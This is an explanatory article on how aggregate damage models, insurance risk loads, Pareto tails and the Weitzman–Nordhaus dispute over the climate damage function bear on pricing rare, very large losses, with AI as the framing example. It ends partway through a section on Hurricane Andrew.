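# Pricing the Risk of AI Catastrophe: Aggregate Damage Models and Extreme Losses

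## How a rare, very large loss gets a price

Pricing the risk of AI catastrophe means putting a sum of money on the harm AI might do, including harm that is very unlikely and very large. Insurers do this when they sell cover to companies that build or use AI systems. Governments do it when they consider a tax on AI or decide who must pay after an accident, and economists do it when they advise on either. Climate economists, hurricane insurers and nuclear regulators did the same for their own subjects decades earlier.

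Most attempts to price a rare, very large loss begin with an *aggregate model*, which gives total loss as one function or average without representing individual events. For example, an analyst might average the losses of past years, or put a quantity such as the volume of AI use into a formula. The alternative is an *explicit scenario*, a described event with its own probability and estimated loss. People who worry about disasters often complain that aggregate figures are too low. They are often right, and a small invented example can show exactly when and why.

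### Expected loss

*Expected loss* is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose thousands of companies use an AI service that causes 200 ordinary incidents a year, such as a wrong refund or a lost file, each costing $50,000. These add up to $10 million a year. The service also has a 1-in-500 chance each year of causing a $20 billion disaster, which adds $40 million ($20 billion divided by 500). The expected loss is therefore $50 million a year, and four fifths of it comes from an event that will probably never happen while the service exists.

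### From expected loss to a tax

An economist who wants to tax the service needs to know how harm changes with use. Suppose the service completes 100 million tasks a year, and that both the ordinary incidents and the chance of disaster rise in proportion to the number of tasks. Each task then adds 50 cents of expected harm. The formula "50 cents times the number of tasks" is a *damage function*, which converts the level of some cause, such as warming or AI use, into a total money loss. The *social cost* of an activity is the money value of the harm that one more unit of it does to everyone, which here is 50 cents per task. The best-known example is the social cost of carbon, the money value of the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

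Average harm per task differs from the social cost of one more task when the damage function curves. Suppose the chance of disaster rises with the square of use. Total expected loss at 100 million tasks is still $50 million, or 50 cents per task, but one more task now adds 90 cents, of which 10 cents comes from ordinary incidents and 80 cents from disaster. An economist with data only from years of light use can easily miss that the curve steepens.

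The idea of taxing an activity by the harm it does goes back to the economist A. C. Pigou. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell, 2010) applies it to activities whose harm is uncertain. In Shavell's model, a firm benefits from each unit of activity, and each unit does some expected harm, which the state cannot observe firm by firm. The state therefore charges every firm the same tax per unit, and each firm expands until the benefit of one more unit falls to the level of the tax. The best tax equals the mean expected harm per unit across all firms, but it leads safe firms to do too little and dangerous firms to do too much.

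Liability is more precise than a tax, because each firm pays for the harm it causes. But a firm can pay only what it has. If the company behind the imaginary service is worth $1 billion, a disaster can cost it at most $1 billion, so its expected liability is $2 million a year instead of $40 million. Shavell points out that a firm that could not pay for the harm itself can often pay a tax on the expected harm in full. A tax can collect the whole $40 million, provided the tax office knows the expected harm is that large.

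### From expected loss to a premium

An insurer looks at the same losses and sets a *premium*, the price of taking them over. The premium has to cover expected loss. It also has to cover the *risk load*, which is what an insurer charges above expected loss for the capital it must hold against bad years. Kreps (1990), in *Reinsurer Risk Loads from Marginal Surplus Requirements*, defined the load as the cost of the extra capital that keeps the company's chance of ruin where it was before it took on the new contract. (A reinsurer is a company that insures insurers.)

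A later paper, Kreps's *Investment-Equivalent Reinsurance Pricing* (1998), contains a formula that fits the imaginary service well. Suppose a reinsurer promises to pay the whole $20 billion if the disaster happens, and has no other business. It collects a premium P, and its shareholders put in capital A. It invests both in government bonds at a risk-free rate r. At the end of the year the money must be enough to pay the full loss S:

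(1 + r)(P + A) = S

The shareholders could have bought ordinary shares instead, so on average, after the expected loss L, they want the return y that ordinary shares would have given them:

(1 + y)A = (1 + r)(P + A) − L

Solving the two equations gives A = (S − L)/(1 + y) and

P = L/(1 + r) + (y − r)(S − L) / [(1 + r)(1 + y)]

The term before the plus sign is the expected loss, discounted for a year's interest, and the term after it is the risk load. Kreps uses 12% as an example of the return on shares. At that return and a risk-free rate of 4%, the reinsurer needs $17.8 billion of capital and charges a risk load of about $1.37 billion a year, 34 times the expected loss of $40 million.

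Kreps also requires that the reinsurer's return vary no more than the return on shares, which in his example has a standard deviation of 20% a year. This condition does not affect the disaster cover, but it determines the load on the ordinary incidents. If those incidents are independent, their yearly total has a standard deviation of about $0.7 million, and an insurer needs only a few million dollars of capital to back them.

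| What the insurer covers | Expected loss a year | Risk load a year |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 ordinary incidents | $10 million | about $0.3 million |
| The disaster, as the reinsurer's only contract | $40 million | about $1,370 million |
| The disaster, as one of ten unrelated disasters of equal size and chance | $40 million | about $135 million |

The bottom row shows why insurers pool risks. A reinsurer with ten such contracts can hold $20 billion against all of them together, because two of the disasters would strike in the same year only about once in 5,600 years. Kreps therefore treats the price of a stand-alone contract as a maximum.

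Kreps points out that the load hardly changes when the probability falls, because it depends on S − L, which hardly changes either. If the disaster had a 1-in-5,000 chance instead of 1 in 500, expected loss would drop by nine tenths but the load would barely change. As the probability approaches zero, the price falls toward a floor, here 6.9% of the sum insured. Kreps notes that underwriters do charge minimum premiums for very remote risks and justify them as a charge for the use of capital.

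Market prices show the same pattern. A catastrophe bond is a loan whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens, and its spread (the yield above the safe return) is the price they charge for taking that risk. *An Application of Geometric Riemannian Pricing Algorithm for Valuing Catastrophe Bonds* (2026) uses the example of a real bond on workers' injuries in California earthquakes, with an expected loss of 0.25% a year and a spread of 2.20%, nearly nine times as much. Bodoff and Gan (2012) found that this multiple falls as expected loss rises, so no single multiple can price every bond.

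The load also moves with the supply of capital. Bloomberg's *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022* reported that catastrophe bonds paid about 5.2% above US Treasury rates early in 2026, down from roughly 11% in early 2023. Nobody thinks hurricanes became half as likely over that period, and the reinsurer Swiss Re attributed the drop to new money entering the market. Evans (2026), in *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*, reported a further decline in October.

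The tax and the premium come from the same distribution of losses, but the tax depends only on the mean, while the premium also depends on the size of the worst loss. An imaginary rival with 1,000 ordinary incidents a year at $50,000 each, and no chance of disaster, would have the same expected loss of $50 million and owe the same tax, but an insurer would charge it almost no risk load.

### What ten years of records contain

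All of these sums depend on knowing the 1-in-500 chance. In practice an analyst usually averages a record of past losses. Suppose the record for the imaginary service covers ten years. The chance that it contains no disaster is (499/500)^10, or 98%, and the average is then $10 million a year, a fifth of the true figure. If the record contains one disaster, the average is about $2 billion a year, about forty times the true figure.

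| Years of records | Chance that they contain no disaster | Average if they contain none | Average if they contain one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | $10 million | $2,010 million |
| 50 | 90% | $10 million | $410 million |
| 100 | 82% | $10 million | $210 million |
| 500 | 37% | $10 million | $50 million |

The ten-year average is unbiased in the statistician's sense. If every possible ten-year history is weighted by its probability, including the very few with two or more disasters, the averages come to exactly $50 million. But the average is too low in most histories, so it usually understates a rare loss, and a government or an insurer lives through only one history. A tax based on the likely record would be 10 cents a task, while one that officials recalculated just after a disaster would be about $20.

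If a disaster has a 1-in-500 chance of happening each year, it takes 347 years of records before the chance of having seen one passes one half. Few industries have records that long, though some have many large losses to study. *Tail Analysis without Parametric Models* (2015) opens with a Danish data set of 2,156 fire losses above one million kroner between 1980 and 1990. Only a handful of those fires are extreme, so an insurer pricing a contract that pays only for the most extreme fires would still have to extrapolate.

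### The Pareto distribution

The imaginary service has two sizes of loss. Real losses come in every size, and what matters is how quickly the big ones thin out. The *tail* is the rare, most extreme part of a range of possible losses, and a *heavy tail* is one that thins so slowly that a few events can make up much of the expected loss. The usual formula for it is the Pareto distribution. The probability that a loss X exceeds some amount x is

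P(X > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x of at least θ

where θ is the smallest loss and α is the *tail index*. A low index means a heavy tail. For an index above 1 the mean is αθ/(α − 1), and the worst fraction p of events carries a share of expected loss equal to p^(1 − 1/α). With an index of 1.2 and the worst 1% of events, that is 0.01 to the power of one sixth, or 46%.

| Tail index α | Mean, as a multiple of the smallest loss | Share of expected loss from the worst 1% of events | Share of events smaller than the mean |
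|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 2 | 10% | 75% |
| 1.5 | 3 | 22% | 81% |
| 1.2 | 6 | 46% | 88% |
| 1.1 | 11 | 66% | 93% |
| 1 or below | infinite | no meaningful figure | all |

The right-hand column is the 98% of the ten-year records again, in a smoother form. Almost everything that happens is milder than the average. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) gives the figure for an index of 1.15, close to the "80/20" rule under which a fifth of the causes produce four fifths of the effects: more than 90% of outcomes look better than the true mean. (The statement in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) that 98% of observations from a Pareto distribution lie below the mean holds only for an index of about 1.02.)

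More data helps, but slowly. *How Much Data Do You Need?* (Taleb, 2018) compares how quickly a sample's average stabilizes under different distributions. A Pareto distribution with an index of 3 needs 543 observations to give an average as stable as one from 30 Gaussian (bell curve) observations. At the index that matches the 80/20 rule, Taleb's approximation gives more than a billion times as many observations as the Gaussian needs.

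### When the mean is infinite

Expected loss becomes infinite when the index α falls to 1. Losses can be sorted into bands, each twice as large as the one below ($1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $4 million, and so on). Going up one band doubles the loss and multiplies its probability by 2^(−α), so each band adds 2^(1 − α) times as much to expected loss as the band below it. At an index of 1.2 this factor is 0.87, so the contributions shrink and their total is finite. At an index of 1 every band adds the same amount, and because there is no largest band, the total is infinite. The St. Petersburg paradox has the same structure. A lottery pays $2 with probability one half, $4 with probability one quarter, $8 with probability one eighth, and so on. Each possible prize adds one dollar to the expected payout, which is therefore infinite, yet few people would pay more than $20 to play.

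This would be a curiosity if real losses had indices well above 1. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collected estimates from many fields, and a good number fall below it:

- earthquake losses, between 0.6 and 1.5
- some wind catastrophes, around 0.7
- the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, around 0.85
- nuclear accidents, between 0.6 and 0.7
- cyber losses, also between 0.6 and 0.7

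No loss can really have an infinite mean, because there is only so much money in the world. Chen and Wang accept this, but argue that infinite-mean models often fit the data better and that capping the losses can give varying or even misleading answers. For example, suppose the index is 0.7, the smallest loss is $1 million, and no loss can exceed a cap. The expected loss per event is about $24 million with a cap of $1 billion and about $208 million with a cap of $1 trillion, so the answer depends mostly on where the analyst put the cap. At an index of 1.2, the same change of cap raises the expected loss only from $4.7 million to $5.7 million.

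Pooling can also increase risk when losses have an infinite mean. When two independent Pareto losses add up to an enormous total, one of them nearly always accounts for most of it. Half of their sum is therefore about 2^(1 − α) times as likely to exceed a very high threshold as a single loss is, where α is the Pareto index. At an index of 1.2, the mean is finite and the factor is 0.87, so two insurers who split both losses are each a little safer. At 0.7, the mean is infinite and the factor is 1.23, so each would be safer keeping its own loss. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) extends this to a market, where parties with infinite-mean losses gain nothing by sharing them, while parties with finite-mean losses prefer to share. *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions* (2026) lists versions of the result for several other families of distributions,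 and even for some losses that tend to offset one another.

In practice insurers write limits into their policies, and a capped loss always has a finite mean. Victims bear any loss above the limit, unless the state has offered a *backstop*, a promise to pay losses above what private insurers or firms can bear.

The price therefore depends heavily on the index, which is hard to measure. The standard method, the Hill estimator, uses only the largest losses, often the top 1% to 5%. It averages the logarithms of their ratios to the smallest loss in the group, then inverts the result. Its standard error is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses used. With 25 large losses, an estimate of 1.2 has a standard error of 0.24, so the mean could plausibly be either finite or infinite.

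### Four ways of missing the tail

An aggregate figure can leave out the worst losses in four ways.

- The record is too short to contain one.
- The analyst fits a formula only to mild cases and then applies it to severe ones.
- The analyst assumes that losses are independent when a single cause can produce many of them at once.
- Nobody listed the event, so it has neither a probability nor a cost.

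Wrongly assuming that losses are independent can leave the expected loss correct but the risk load far too small. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million to an AI failure. The expected loss is $100 million a year whether or not the failures are linked. If they are independent, annual claims will exceed $200 million less than once in 500 years. If one fault hits every firm together, the insurer will pay $10 billion about once a century and nothing in other years. Insurers use the term *accumulation* for many policies suffering losses from the same cause at the same time. A tax set at the expected loss would be correct in both cases, but a premium without the risk load would be far too low in the second. Accumulation can also distort the estimate of expected loss, because thirty years of claims records will probably not include the fault.

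For AI, the most obvious gap is the loss record. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which applies insurance mathematics to AI subscriptions, there are no historical losses from AI catastrophes to calibrate a model, and the only substitute is data from events such as cloud outages and faulty software updates. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by insurers and AI researchers, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) see signs that the tail of AI losses is thickening. They also doubt that a longer record would solve the problem. By their estimate, the length of task an AI agent can complete alone doubles about every four months, so even two-year-old losses come from much weaker technology.

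### Putting the tail in

An aggregate figure can include a disaster. The $50 million for the imaginary service does, because the example put one there, and a damage function can do so with an extra term. Statistical methods can also estimate what a record has probably missed. The method in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) starts from the largest loss that is physically possible. It stretches the scale so that this maximum moves to infinity, fits a Pareto-type tail to the stretched data, and converts the result back into a finite mean, the "shadow mean". *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) reports shadow means for deaths in war. When the data include the smaller wars, the shadow mean is almost three times the plain average.

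Such a correction is only as reliable as its assumptions about losses that nobody has observed, and the same is true of the invented disaster. If the disaster had a 1-in-50 annual chance, the service's expected loss would be $410 million a year, and with a 1-in-5,000 chance it would be $14 million. Ten years without a disaster are consistent with all three probabilities, since even at 1 in 50 such a run happens 82% of the time. An analyst who can describe the disaster but cannot defend any probability for it faces what economists call *Knightian uncertainty*, and cannot calculate an expected loss from the $20 billion figure.

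## Climate change: the social cost of carbon and the dispute over its tail

Climate economists have spent more than thirty years putting a price on damage that mostly has not happened yet. Their best-known tool is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), an aggregate model that William Nordhaus of Yale University published in 1992 and has updated since. Its main output is the social cost of carbon. From 2009, Nordhaus argued with Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, over whether such a model can price a small chance of catastrophe.

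### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to a dollar figure

DICE is a loop of a few equations. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, set out the current version before adding an AI sector to it. For each period the model works through these steps:

1. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output.
2. Output causes emissions, at a rate per dollar that falls over time, minus the share that firms pay to avoid.
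3. Emissions accumulate in the atmosphere and raise the temperature. DICE assumes a *climate sensitivity* (the long-run warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide) of 3°C.
4. The damage function turns the temperature into a lost share of output. The current one takes about 0.35% of output times the square of the warming, so 3°C costs about 3.1%.
5. People consume or invest what is left, and investment becomes the next period's capital.
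6. The model adds up the value of consumption over all future years, with less weight on later ones.

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon by comparing two model runs that differ by one tonne of emissions and discounting the lost consumption to its present value.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. A trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At 2°C of warming, damage rises by 1.4% of output per additional degree (2 × 0.35% × 2). World output is about $135 trillion, so a degree costs $1.9 trillion a year and a tonne costs about 85 cents a year. The warming lasts for centuries. If the yearly damage grows with the economy and the discount rate is two percentage points above the growth rate, the total present value is $42 per tonne (85 cents divided by 0.02). With a gap of one point, it is $85. In Ye and colleagues' full run of DICE, a tonne emitted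 in 2025 costs $84 if climate policy stays weak and $69 if the world follows the best policy, in 2019 dollars.

The damage function affects the social cost of carbon only through its slope at the temperatures a model run passes through. A catastrophe at 6°C adds almost nothing to the price if the run never gets near 6°C.

### Two damage functions that agree at low temperatures

Nordhaus assumed that damage rises with the square of warming, and most later modellers did the same. Weitzman thought that economists used the square because they were used to it. In Weitzman (2010), *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (GHG means greenhouse gas), he looked at what happens with a steeper curve. Both curves can be written as a loss of x/(1 + x), where T is the warming in degrees:

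quadratic: x = 0.0024 T²

steep: x = 0.0024 T² + 0.0000051 T^6.754

The coefficients match those listed for Weitzman's function in *Liabilities for the social cost of carbon* (Agarwala and Tol, 2026). The second term is tiny at low temperatures and dominates at high ones.

| Warming | Loss of output, quadratic | Loss of output, steep |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 2.5°C | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
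| 4°C | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 6°C | 8% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

Evidence from one or two degrees of warming is little help in choosing between these curves. Weitzman chose his losses at high temperatures rather than estimating them, and Nordhaus's 8% loss at 6°C is also an extrapolation. Nordhaus accepted in a 2010 discussion draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, that few studies of impacts went beyond 2.5°C. The economist Robert Pindyck has complained for years that damage functions have no real basis in theory or data. He thinks that even if economists knew future emissions and temperatures exactly, they could say very little about the harm. He still thinks early emissions cuts are valuable as insurance against a possible catastrophe.

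### Damage at the average temperature and average damage

The steep curve matters even if high warming is unlikely. Suppose there is a 90% chance of 2°C and a 10% chance of 6°C. The average warming is 2.4°C, and the steep function gives a loss of 1.5% at that temperature. But the average loss is 0.9 × 1.0% + 0.1 × 50%, or 5.9%, so a model that uses only the average temperature misses three quarters of the expected loss. With the quadratic function, the loss at the average temperature is 1.4% and the average loss is 1.6%, so using the average temperature makes little difference.

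A model that applies a steep damage function to the expected temperature can still leave out the tail. To include it, the modeller has to calculate the damage at each possible temperature and then average the results, which requires probabilities for extreme temperatures.

### How likely is extreme warming?

In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, put climate sensitivity at 3°C, with a likely range of 2°C to 4.5°C. Weitzman took this to mean a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. He then fitted three distributions to those two points: a normal with a thin tail, a lognormal with a heavier one, and a Pareto with the heaviest, at a tail index of about 3. The chance of 10°C or more is below one in a million under the normal, 0.1% under the lognormal and 1.4% under the Pareto.

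His earlier estimate was higher still. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman averaged 22 published studies and got a 5% chance of a sensitivity above 7°C and a 1% chance of one above 10°C. He then adjusted for the greenhouse gases that warming itself releases, for example from thawing permafrost. Sensitivity is 1.2/(1 − g), where g measures how strongly warming feeds on itself, so a sensitivity of 7°C corresponds to a g of 0.828. An outside estimate was that the extra gases add 0.067 to g, which raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded this to a 5% chance of more than 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

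A small calculation combines the three tails with the two damage functions. It assumes that carbon dioxide doubles and that the milder half of the probability sits at 2°C. The right-hand columns show how much of their income people would give up to avoid the warming altogether. They depend on people's aversion to risk, which economists usually describe with the utility function

U(C) = C^(1 − η)/(1 − η)

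where C is consumption and η is the degree of risk aversion. With η = 2, a common choice, utility is −1/C, so a loss of half of one's income hurts much more than fifty losses of 1% spread over fifty people.

| Upper tail | Average loss, quadratic | Average loss, steep | Sacrifice, quadratic | Sacrifice, steep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3% | 8% | 3% | 11% |
| Lognormal | 3% | 9% | 3% | 23% |
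| Pareto | 3% | 10% | 4% | everything |

Measured in money, the damage function matters far more than the tail, because nobody can lose more than 100% of output. With risk aversion, the tail matters enormously, but only under the steep function. The bottom right entry reflects an infinite mean, like that of a Pareto loss with an index below 1. With η = 2, the harm to utility is exactly x. Each doubling of the temperature multiplies x by about 108 under the steep function but divides the Pareto probability by only about 8. Under the quadratic function, x rises only fourfold per doubling, so its mean is finite.

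### The dismal theorem

Someone could avoid the infinite entry by rejecting the Pareto tail. Weitzman's *dismal theorem*, the main result of the 2009 paper, was meant to show that this is harder than it looks. Its assumptions are few:

- There are two periods, now and about two centuries ahead. Consumption is 1 now and C in the future, after climate damage.
- People are risk-averse at every level of consumption, however low.
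- The logarithm of C varies around its mean by a scale parameter s, which nobody knows.
- People learn about s from n observations, starting from a prior belief that gives large values of s a probability falling as a power of s, s^(−k).
- No prior knowledge limits how far consumption could fall.

If people knew s, and the logarithm of C had a normal distribution, one certain unit of future consumption would be worth

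exp(−δ − ημ + η²s²/2)

units today, where δ is the rate at which people discount the future and μ is the expected growth in the logarithm of consumption. This is a finite number, and much of standard economics relies on formulas like it.

Uncertainty about s can make large falls much more likely while barely changing the middle of the distribution. If s is certain to be 1, a fall of five units has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If there is instead a 10% chance that s is 2, which would make the same fall only 2.5 standard deviations, its overall probability rises to about one in 1,600, more than 2,000 times as high. When s can take any positive value, the mixture of these normal distributions is a Student-t distribution. Its tail thins as a power of the distance, with an exponent of n + k, while the tail of a normal distribution thins faster than exponentially.

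More data raises the exponent, but with any finite number of observations the tail still falls only as a power. The value of an extra unit of consumption grows exponentially as the logarithm of C falls. Exponential growth eventually outweighs any power-law decline, so the expected value of a guaranteed future unit is infinite. Weitzman proved the result for a wide class of starting distributions, including some that have no tail once s is known.

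To get a usable number, Weitzman set a floor D under consumption that depends on a parameter λ, which measures how much consumption society would give up to lower the risk of its own end. He modelled λ on the value of a statistical life, roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. With η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ), or about 1% of today's consumption if λ is 100 and 0.1% if λ is 1,000. His theorem is that, for any n and k, the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as λ grows.

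Willingness to pay can approach all of consumption but cannot exceed it. With η = 2, the share of consumption people would give up to remove a probability q of falling to the floor is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a 0.5% risk, this share is 33% if λ is 100, 83% if λ is 1,000 and 98% if λ is 10,000. Weitzman gives the 83% figure and adds that nobody knows what λ should be for a whole civilization.

### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's answers

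Nordhaus objected to the utility function. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike is 10^−20 or far smaller, and no society behaves like that. He thought it more realistic to treat near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which removes the infinity.

Weitzman had already answered a version of this objection, which Nordhaus first raised in January 2009. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he agreed that it is easy to remove the infinity by capping the utility function or cutting off the distribution. But the answer then depends on where the cap or cutoff is set, as it does for Pareto losses with an infinite mean, and nobody has a good reason for choosing one place over another.

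Nordhaus did offer a reason for one cap, based on 400,000 years of temperature and carbon dioxide records from the Vostok ice core in Antarctica. Past warming released carbon dioxide, so the raw correlation between the two overstates how much warming the gas causes and can serve as an upper limit. The correlation implied about 10.8°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide, and he suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12°C.

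The earlier table allows a test of this. With the steep function, the sacrifice falls from all income to about 40% of it if the Pareto tail stops at 12°C, and to about 81% if the tail stops at 20°C. Nordhaus's cap therefore makes the infinite result finite but still very large. With the quadratic function, the cap barely changes the result. This supports Weitzman's claim that a physical limit on temperature would not settle the question, because damage at high temperatures is just as uncertain.

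Nordhaus also questioned how Weitzman had combined the 22 studies. Weitzman averaged their 95th percentiles, but pooling independent studies narrows the range. Nordhaus gave the example of estimating a mean from one group of 10 observations and another of 10,000, where the averaged 95th percentile is about 18 times as high as the correct one. Weitzman conceded the point in principle. He replied that most of the studies were rival models, not repeated measurements of the same thing, and that he would still worry if the 5% chance were really 2%.

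Nordhaus then looked for fat tails in economic history. He collected data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 and measured ten-year declines. Output fell by at least 15% in 11% of cases and by more than half in 1.1%. The tail index of these disasters was about 4.2, or 2.4 if he counted only falls of more than 70%. In his simplified version of the theorem, the infinity appears only if risk aversion exceeds one plus the index. With an index of 3, risk aversion would have to be above 4, which is more than economists usually observe. This is useful evidence about wars and revolutions but weaker evidence about a warming planet, because the countries that collapsed had neighbours to trade with and to send aid.

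The most important practical objection was that governments could see disaster coming and change course in time to avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman accepted that this would be decisive for a pollutant that clears quickly. But about 70% of each unit of carbon dioxide added to the air remains after 10 years, 35% after 100 and 20% after 1,000. By the time the danger is clear, it may be too late for anything except cooling the planet artificially, which has its own risks. He called whether learning could prevent the worst outcomes an open question, and said that no cost-benefit analysis had yet modelled learning formally. He had also noted that heavy spending on clean energy is hard to reverse if it proves unnecessary, so irreversibility can also be a reason to wait.

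Weitzman argued that if the fat-tailed and thin-tailed models seem equally likely, policy should lean toward the fat-tailed one, because an error would do much more harm if that model were true. He compared this to a homeowner with conflicting advice, who would lean toward buying fire insurance. But this argument favours whoever proposes the worst disaster. Nordhaus warned that a person who accepted the theorem would be overwhelmed by anxiety about endless improbable catastrophes. Weitzman replied that there were only about half a dozen serious candidates, among them pandemics, nuclear proliferation and "runaway computer systems", and that evidence could show which were more likely. Astronomers, for instance, know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past impacts. He estimated that a climate cataclysm in the next two centuries was about 10,000 times as likely as a very large asteroid impact.

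Nordhaus concluded in 2010 that no one had found a "loaded gun", meaning proof that the infinite case applies to climate change. But he distinguished the infinite case from a milder one, in which the sum is finite and the tail still changes the answer a great deal. The milder case is already a problem for anyone setting a price, and the 40% and 81% above are both finite.

### How much the choice of function still matters

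The damage function still moves the carbon price more than almost anything else. Ye and colleagues report prices for 2025 under the best climate policy, in a scenario where AI raises growth modestly, as earlier information technology did. Their main damage function gives $53 per tonne of carbon dioxide in 2019 dollars. Two alternatives from a recent meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) give $29 and $599. Changing the discount rate, which economists have argued about for much longer, moves the price only between $40 and $118. The damage function also changes how much warming the best policy allows this century, from 3.2°C with the function that gives $29 to 1.8°C with the one that gives $599.

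Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and not so far between*, had found a similar sensitivity. They combined published damage estimates and corrected for duplication among studies, which had made the damage curve look too flat. Replacing the damage function in DICE with their preferred one raised the social cost of carbon for 2015 three- to four-fold. The result depended heavily on how they treated speculative estimates for warming above 4°C.

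An economist can average several damage functions instead of picking one. Agarwala and Tol fitted ten curves of nine kinds to published estimates of the total effect of climate change, and weighted each curve by how well it fitted. Seven curves share 98% of the weight. Weitzman's steep function, with its original coefficients, gets a weight of less than 10^−46, and even the current DICE function gets less than 0.001%.

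The weights are little help in estimating losses from extreme warming. At 6°C the seven leading curves all give losses between about 4% and 6.5%, but they agree because the same estimates shaped all of them, and nobody has measured an economy at 6°C. At higher temperatures the curves diverge. Two of the seven, with 22% of the weight between them, contain a high power of temperature with a positive sign, which helps them fit the data at low temperatures. At 12°C, one implies that warming makes the world about 5% richer, and the other about 30% richer. Nobody believes these gains, but the fit to the data cannot rule them out.

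The ten fitted curves in their comparison also give low prices, from $1 to $15 per tonne of carbon in 2005 dollars. A tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so $15 is about $4 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Weitzman's function gives $17, less than the $19 from the current DICE function. This is probably because the model uses a single central climate sensitivity of 3°C, which keeps the temperature in the range where Weitzman's curve is the lower of the two, below the range where it rises steeply.

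### Adding tipping points one by one

A *tipping point* is a threshold beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly, as when an ice sheet is lost. The review *Omitted Damages* lists rapid sea level rise and methane from permafrost among the effects that standard estimates leave out. Economists can add such events to a model as explicit scenarios.

Adding tipping points and other catastrophic impacts to the models has raised estimates of the social cost of carbon, though by less than changing the damage function can. In 2021 Simon Dietz and colleagues put eight tipping points into one model and found that together they raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%. The distribution was skewed upward, with a roughly 10% chance that tipping points more than double the figure. Howard and Sterner used a cruder method, adding catastrophic impacts to the damage function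 itself. Their estimate of the social cost rose three- to four-fold without those impacts and four- to five-fold with them.

Dietz and colleagues could include only tipping points that earlier researchers had already modelled, and the costs of those tipping points are uncertain, so the smaller effect of the itemized version does not prove that the tail is small. Still, it is evidence that explicit scenarios do not always produce frightening totals. Some of these events unfold over centuries, so discounting shrinks their cost, and others are small next to ordinary warming damage.

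### What the US government does with the figure

US agencies have used the social cost of carbon to judge regulations, and its official value has depended on choices unrelated to the tail. Agarwala and Tol recount that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut it from $43 a tonne to between $3 and $5 during President Trump's first term by raising the discount rate and counting only damage inside the United States. Counting only domestic damage lowers the value greatly because most of the harm from any country's emissions falls on other countries. In Agarwala and Tol's main estimate, a tonne of carbon does about $7 of damage worldwide, of which China bears 84 cents and Germany 28 cents.

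A 2025 memorandum from the Trump White House told agencies to ignore the social cost of carbon unless a statute explicitly requires it. At the start of 2026 the EPA was reconsidering its estimate, and one option was to drop the calculation from all federal permitting and regulatory decisions.

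## Hurricanes: from average past losses to simulated events

Hurricane insurers learn much sooner than climate economists whether their estimates were right, because claims arrive within months of a storm. In August 1992, Hurricane Andrew cost Florida's insurers more than most of them had thought any hurricane could. Over the following years, the industry stopped relying on the average of its past hurricane losses and began simulating individual storms.

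### Averaging thirty years of losses

Before Hurricane Andrew, many American home insurers priced hurricanes with a procedure from ISO, an organization that collects claims data for the industry. Bradshaw and Homan described it a few months before the storm in *Homeowners Excess Wind Loads*, using Connecticut figures from 1961 to 1989. For each year, the actuary divided wind losses on home policies by all other losses on those policies. The median ratio was 5.2%. A year counted as exceptional if its ratio exceeded both 25% and one and a half times the median. Only 1985, the year of Hurricane Gloria, qualified, with a ratio of 47%. The actuary spread that year's excess over the median (42 percentage points) across all 29 years and made a small adjustment, which gave a hurricane charge of 1.4% on top of ordinary losses.

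Bradshaw and Homan then used a simple computer model to estimate that a storm of a strength expected once in 50 years would cause a loss equal to 137% of a year's other losses. Including that loss in one year out of 50 raised the charge from 1.4% to 3.8%.

Such an average can be too low or too high. Most experts thought that Florida had just had its quietest thirty years for hurricanes, so its average was too low. South Carolina's record included Hurricane Hugo, which struck in 1989. The procedure treated Hugo as a storm that comes every thirty years, but experts thought once a century or less often was more likely.

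The procedure also ignored new building on the coast. *Hurricane Insurance Protection in Florida* (Lecomte and Gahagan, 1998) reports that the insured value of Florida's coastal property rose from $333 billion in 1980 to $872 billion in 1993. Correcting old losses for inflation does not account for this kind of growth. Karen Clark, who founded the modelling company Applied Insurance Research (AIR) in 1987, gave the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). The earthquake cost $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, but some estimates for a repeat exceeded $30 billion.

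### Hurricane Andrew

Andrew came ashore about 20 miles south of downtown Miami on August 24, 1992, and cost insurers $15.5 billion. Hugo, the most expensive hurricane until then, had cost them $4.2 billion. Clark recalled in Insurance & Technology that people in the industry had somehow settled on $7 billion as the most a hurricane could cost.

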